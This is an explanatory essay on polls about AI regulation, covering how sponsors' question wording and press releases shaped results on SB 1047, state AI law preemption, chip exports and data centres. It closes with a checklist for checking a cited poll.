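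A high response rate matters more than a large sample. If the surveyor picks 400 employees at random, 300 reply and 60% of those want slower development, then between 45% and 70% of the 400 want it, whatever the 100 who didn't reply think. The comparable range for the 2023 survey of researchers was 5% to 90%. Sampling error would add a few points at either end.

The questionnaire could begin with Grace and colleagues' question, so that company staff could be compared with published researchers. It could then ask which speed people would prefer if only their own company changed its pace. An employee who picks "somewhat slower" for the whole industry but "current speed" for the company wants companies to slow down together, while one who picks "somewhat slower" both times would accept falling behind rivals. The survey would need the companies' consent, and they may not want to know, or want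 others to know, how many of their staff are in each group.

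## Using polls in arguments over AI policy

Many of the polls about AI that campaigners and politicians cite come from organisations that want one side to win. In March 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others, commissioned a survey and shared it with a single news outlet. Jones (2026) reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that the coalition called the subject "a vote-moving issue". Sponsors choose the questions and which results to announce, and journalists and campaigners then shorten the announcement, though a sponsor's interest doesn't make the answers false.

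### From sponsor to headline

Demand Progress, an advocacy group, had Tavern Research survey 2,257 likely voters on 24–25 November 2025, while Republicans in Congress were trying to pass a bill to stop states from regulating AI. The full questions are in Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025). When one question simply described the bill, 52% thought states should be able to make their own AI laws and 35% thought they shouldn't.

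The press release, Demand Progress' *Poll* (2025), omits that result and leads with a stronger one. It reports that 70% of Democratic voters and 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose the bill. But in the question behind those figures, Tavern Research told respondents that the bill came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans, and it asked only people who had called themselves Democrats.

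The 79% therefore describes only people who called themselves Democrats but appear as independents in the tables, perhaps because the tables use party registration. Judging from the overall result, they were about a tenth of the 747 people who answered, or some 80 people, so the margin of error is about 9 points. Among all independents, 54% wanted states to be able to make AI laws.

Naming Trump probably changed the answers too. When the question didn't mention him, 47% of Democrats said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who backed such a bill. When it named him and specified a Democratic member, 61% said they would be less likely to support that member.

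Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) described a poll of 2,257 likely voters and repeated several of the figures for independents without mentioning the filter. Demand Progress's press release gives Republican figures for some questions but not for the questions behind those figures, so a careful reader could have suspected a filter.

### Opposite majorities within four days

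TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, found a majority for the opposite view at almost the same time. For TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), Morning Consult asked 1,978 registered voters on 22–24 November to choose between "a single national development policy" for AI and 50 states "mandating their own". There was no "not sure" option, and 71% chose the national policy. The voters then answered a series of questions, most of which gave reasons to prefer national rules, and chose again. This time 75% chose the national policy, the figure TechNet put at the top of its summary.

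The two polls are compatible because people can want a national policy and still want their own state to be able to add to it. Demand Progress offered that option, and 53% preferred a minimum federal standard that states could exceed, while 34% preferred a single standard that they couldn't. (About a third of the original respondents were missing by that question, probably because they had given up on a long survey.) TechNet didn't offer a combination, but 70% of its respondents agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents", so its 71% is poor evidence for blocking state laws.

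TechNet's summary also drops a word from one of its questions. It reports that 68% think state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI, but respondents were asked about "*national* security standards". Someone could easily want the federal government to handle national security and still want California to regulate chatbots for children.

Groups that oppose blocking state AI laws also wrote questions that favoured their side. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 70% said Congress shouldn't ban states from regulating AI and technology because a ban could weaken protections for children. People who agreed may have been expressing support for child safety more than for states' right to regulate. Tech Oversight Project (2026) polled Congressman Jay Obernolte's constituents while he was promoting a bill to limit state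 AI laws. It reports that 56% opposed his efforts to "weaken" California's laws on catastrophic risk. If the question used that word, the wording encouraged disapproval.

### Checking a campaign memo

Campaigners often combine many polls in one document, which makes it harder to notice what each poll asked. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, has 24 entries, including one poll that appears twice. The group begins by claiming that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", and that polls from "the past decade" consistently show this.

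The oldest poll on the list dates from December 2021, less than four and a half years before the memo. None of the polls found a majority opposed to all AI development. The closest result was from the Future of Life Institute, where 57% opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, but most of them would accept it once it was safe and controllable.

The table compares five of the memo's claims with the original polls.

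| Public Citizen's claim | The original poll |
|---|---|
| In 2023, 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down and 82% didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves. | Both figures are correct. |
| 80% would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly (Gallup). | Correct, but in the same survey 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. |
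| "Only 1 in 10 voters think the president should regulate AI" (Fox News). | 11% trusted the president *most* to regulate it. The most popular choice was the tech industry, with 28%. |
| Only 5% want AI developed "as quickly as possible" (Future of Life Institute). | The 5% were answering a question about superhuman AI. |
| Americans reject the idea that competition with China justifies "leaving AI unregulated" (AI Policy Institute). | People preferred a "careful, controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. Neither option mentioned leaving AI unregulated. |

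Public Citizen copied the numbers accurately, but its descriptions of the questions and its omissions distort the findings. The omission from the Fox News poll matters most, because Public Citizen argues in the memo that any lawmaker who sides with "Big Tech" is on the wrong side of public opinion. The TechNet poll is also missing from the list.

Five of the 24 entries come from the AI Policy Institute, so the agreement among the entries is weaker evidence than it seems. But Pew Research Center and Quinnipiac University, which don't campaign on AI, also found majorities worried about too little regulation. Public Citizen could easily have defended that narrower claim.

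### Five polls on one bill

The clearest example of competing polls concerned SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions. Supporters relied on the *California Likely Voter Survey*, commissioned in May by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill. The AI Policy Institute followed in July with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024).

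The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, paid for the poll in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* by Rosenblatt (2024). In September, Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's co-sponsors, released a national YouGov poll. The same week, the AI Policy Institute worked with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI, on a questionnaire both could accept. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* by the AI Policy Institute reports the results.

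| Poll | What respondents read about the bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *California Likely Voter Survey*, May | Safety tests and safeguards, with examples of the disasters they could prevent | 77% support |
| AI Policy Institute, 9 July | Safety tests and liability, then arguments from both sides | 59% support, 20% oppose, 22% not sure |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | A new state agency, large fines for small startups, and companies leaving California | 28% support, 46% oppose, 26% neutral |
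| Economic Security California Action, 11–13 September | Safety tests and safeguards, with examples of disasters | Nearly 80% support |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, 13–14 September | The bill's main requirements, then arguments from both sides | 62% support, 25% oppose |

Rosenblatt's question mentioned "orders from state bureaucrats" but not safety. Just before it, respondents read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, which is more than half as many as the state already had. He concluded that voters were greatly concerned about the bill's effect on innovation and jobs, but he didn't ask them about this in any of the five questions he published. Teri Olle, who directs Economic Security California Action, told The American Prospect that even such leading questions hadn't produced a majority against the bill.

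The joint poll is the best evidence of the five. Its 62% is close to the 59% the institute found in July with its own wording, though the July poll had a margin of error of 5.2 points, making it only about as precise as a random sample of 350 people. Even the joint wording helped supporters slightly by giving the bill's full name, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act.

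The bill's lead shrank when respondents heard more from its opponents. It was 37 points on the first question, 26 points when people compared a longer set of arguments (54% to 28%), and 15 points when they read which politicians, newspapers and technology figures were on each side (48% to 33%). The bill might therefore have lost some support in a real campaign, though it led in all three of these results.

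The joint poll is also one of the few to ask people to weigh the concentration of power against another danger. Opponents of SB 1047 argued that it would centralise power by harming open-source AI. When asked which risk concerned them more, 54% of likely voters in California chose malicious use of AI, and 31% chose the concentration of power in large companies and closed models. Many people worry about both when pollsters ask about each separately.

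Campaigners on the winning side exaggerated too. AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* called the 59% "an overwhelming majority", and Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) called it "broad and overwhelming support". A press release from the bill's sponsors later counted "77% of California voters" as part of their coalition, although answering a survey question is not the same as joining a campaign.

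### Chips and data centres in 2026

Two years later the arguments had moved to chip exports and data centres. A June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll found that 64% of likely voters would restrict sales of advanced chips "when national security requires it", while 25% would maximise exports. The wording of the first option assumes that security requires restrictions, which is what the two sides disagree about.

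The institute also asked about the MATCH Act, which would make companies in allied countries follow American rules against selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Of those polled, 63% supported the act and 14% opposed it (AI Policy Institute, 2026). The question's wording did not include any drawbacks, such as lost sales or a quarrel with allies.

Advocates of a slowdown can't count people who favor export controls as supporters, because the controls are meant to slow China and would leave the most capable AI in fewer countries. Support for the MATCH Act was higher among Republicans (77%) than Democrats (59%), but in AP-NORC's September poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast.

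After the November midterms, campaigners could cite votes as well as polls. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers for Talking Points Memo, reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres. Frances also counted 41 measures, but only 28 that would limit building. If the two lists are the same, at most 28 of the 40 approved measures would limit building.

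In an August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of local data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic traits. These adjustments make the result better evidence than a simple comparison of voters, but people may also have turned against data centres because Trump supported them. When respondents explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and only 13% mentioned a general distrust of AI or its industry.

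### What a majority can justify

Vox concluded from the institute's 2023 poll that voters wanted AI to slow down, that politicians should know this, and that knowing it might embolden them to adopt more cautious policies. Buterin similarly used his polls to explain why licensing was unpopular.

The usual reply is that public support for slowing AI down doesn't settle which law to pass. In that same 2023 poll, far fewer people supported a legally enforced pause than wanted a slowdown. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, he objected to its design, writing that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, according to Fortune (2024). Even if a poll shows that people want safety tests, it can't show whether the size of a model is a good way to decide which ones to test. The bill's supporters could answer that voters leave such details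 to legislators, who had passed it. Politicians have good reason to look for a workable policy when a large, stable majority wants AI to slow down, but that majority is only a weak reason to prefer a particular bill.

Sceptics also say that support is shallow because few people base their vote on AI. The July survey on SB 1047 fits this view. It found that 59% supported the bill and 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it. Only 38% said they would be more likely to re-elect a representative who did, while 47% said it would make no difference. The economy and the state of democracy also outranked AI as issues in the 2026 midterms.

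Politicians can safely ignore a preference with low salience, but low salience doesn't show that people are insincere or mistaken. People want safe drinking water without ranking it among their top issues. Supporting SB 1047 also carried little electoral risk, since only 16% of respondents said they would be more likely to vote against a representative who backed it.

Another objection is that the public knows too little about AI. Respondents to the July survey seemed to recognise some of the limits of their knowledge. 20% weren't sure whether companies should take safety measures, compared with 34% for a new state division to oversee developers and 35% for a public cloud computing platform.

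The institute nevertheless used answers to detailed questions to argue against the AI company Anthropic, which wanted to amend the bill. AI Policy Institute's *Poll* reports that 69% of respondents wanted whistleblower protections to cover contractors and a broad range of safety concerns, and the institute's director claimed an "undeniable public mandate" for the unamended version. That conclusion is far too strong, because most respondents had probably never considered the scope of whistleblower protections.

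Expertise doesn't settle how fast AI should advance either. In 2023, AI researchers were almost evenly split between wanting faster and slower progress. They can estimate the risks better than most people, but how much risk everyone should accept in return for new medicines or higher incomes depends on values. Polls can measure those values if the questions state what people would give up.

### Whether opinion makes a moratorium possible

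*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious argument, that public fear could help make an international moratorium stable. It uses a game in which two rival states each choose to pause work on superintelligence or race to build it. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A state that races is more likely to win, but it then has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a loss of *C* for both states.

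If the other state pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *P* − 1.

Here *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), *B* measures the advantage gained by racing, and *P* is the rival's chance of winning if both states pause. For two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1, *P* = 0.5), with *B* = 1.5, the threshold is about 1.6, meaning that losing control would have to be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A second formula gives the threshold at which a state would pause even if its rival kept racing, which is about 8.9 in the same example. Between those two values, a moratorium can hold only if each state trusts the other to keep it.

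Roussel and colleagues argue that governments act on the downsides they perceive, and that these perceived downsides are growing. As evidence of the growth, they cite expert statements, government actions and 2023 polls in which 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction and 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity. Single results from one year can't show an increase. They also use the 61% to corroborate the Future of Life Institute's finding that 64% don't want superintelligence until it is safe, but the 2023 poll asked a different question more than two years earlier. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the institute, which campaigns for a ban.

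Even a proven rise in public fear wouldn't show that *C* had crossed the threshold. Someone can be frightened of extinction and still think losing to China would be worse, so pollsters would have to ask people to compare the two. The model also depends on the Chinese government's view of the risk, which American polls don't measure. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that public concern doesn't necessarily change policy, but cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as evidence that governments were responding. President Trump later rolled back some of Biden's safety measures, as Common Dreams notes, so official concern can also fall.

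Polls about international rules give mixed support for the argument. In the May 2026 Fox News poll described by Balara, voters were almost evenly divided over coordinating AI rules with other countries. But the Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports large majorities in both parties for treaties to regulate large-scale AI. The program chose policies for this series because earlier surveys had found them popular with both parties, so agreement was likely. A treaty that regulates AI is also much milder than a moratorium. Americans would probably accept a president negotiating over AI, but these polls don't show that they would support a moratorium.

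### Whether polls change what officials do

No study appears to have isolated the effect of an AI poll on an official's vote. Several cases suggest that the effect is often small. Legislators amended SB 1047 although the institute's poll had found opposition to the changes Anthropic wanted, and Anthropic's chief executive called the new version "substantially improved". Newsom then vetoed the bill about two weeks after YouGov found nearly 80% support for it. GovTech's *How Big Tech Won Big Against Regulation in California This Year* reports that fewer than 20 of about 60 bills to restrain the technology industry passed, although most voters in a recent poll thought the industry was too powerful.

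In 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws, the outcome favoured in Common Sense Media's poll. But the group had also led a coalition of 77 organisations against the ban, so its poll may have made no difference. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had avoided taking a position when Demand Progress published its December poll, and the group used the results to press him for one.

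There is better evidence that politicians and donors respond to public opinion in general. Talking Points Memo's researchers say many Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted data centre construction as the midterms approached. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, by HR NEWS (2026), summarises an investigation by The Intercept, which found that the two largest networks of AI campaign funds spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then largely stopped. The Intercept attributes this to public hostility to data centres and AI. Candidates and donors could have learned about that hostility from protests and local meetings as well as from polls.

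Polls can also be designed to frighten candidates. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) describes an October survey in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio for Guardrails Action, a group that wants strong AI rules. About three-quarters of voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI companies or their executives. But people can easily say this in a survey and still vote for their usual party.

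Researchers could measure the effect of polls by sending some legislators, chosen at random, an accurate estimate of opinion in their own districts before a vote on AI. If those legislators then voted with their districts more often than the others did, the information probably changed some votes.

### Checking a poll that someone cites

A reader can find most of the problems described here by looking up the full results, often called toplines, and checking eight things.

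| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | Whether the question gives a reason for one side, names a politician or uses words such as "careful" or "bureaucrats" |
| Options | Whether people could say "not sure", choose a middle position or combine two policies |
| Sample | Who answered this particular question, how many of them there were and how the pollster recruited them |
| Date | When the interviews took place, and whether an older result used the same question |
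| Sponsor | Who paid for the poll, and what they wanted to happen |
| Full results | Which questions came earlier, and which results the press release leaves out |
| Stated cost | Whether the question mentions what people would lose, such as money, time or a lead over China |
| Match with the policy | Whether people were answering about the actual law or about a goal that several laws could serve |

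Anyone citing a poll can put most of this in two sentences, such as "In a July 2024 web-panel survey of 1,000 Californians that gave arguments for and against SB 1047, 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% weren't sure. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, ran the survey."
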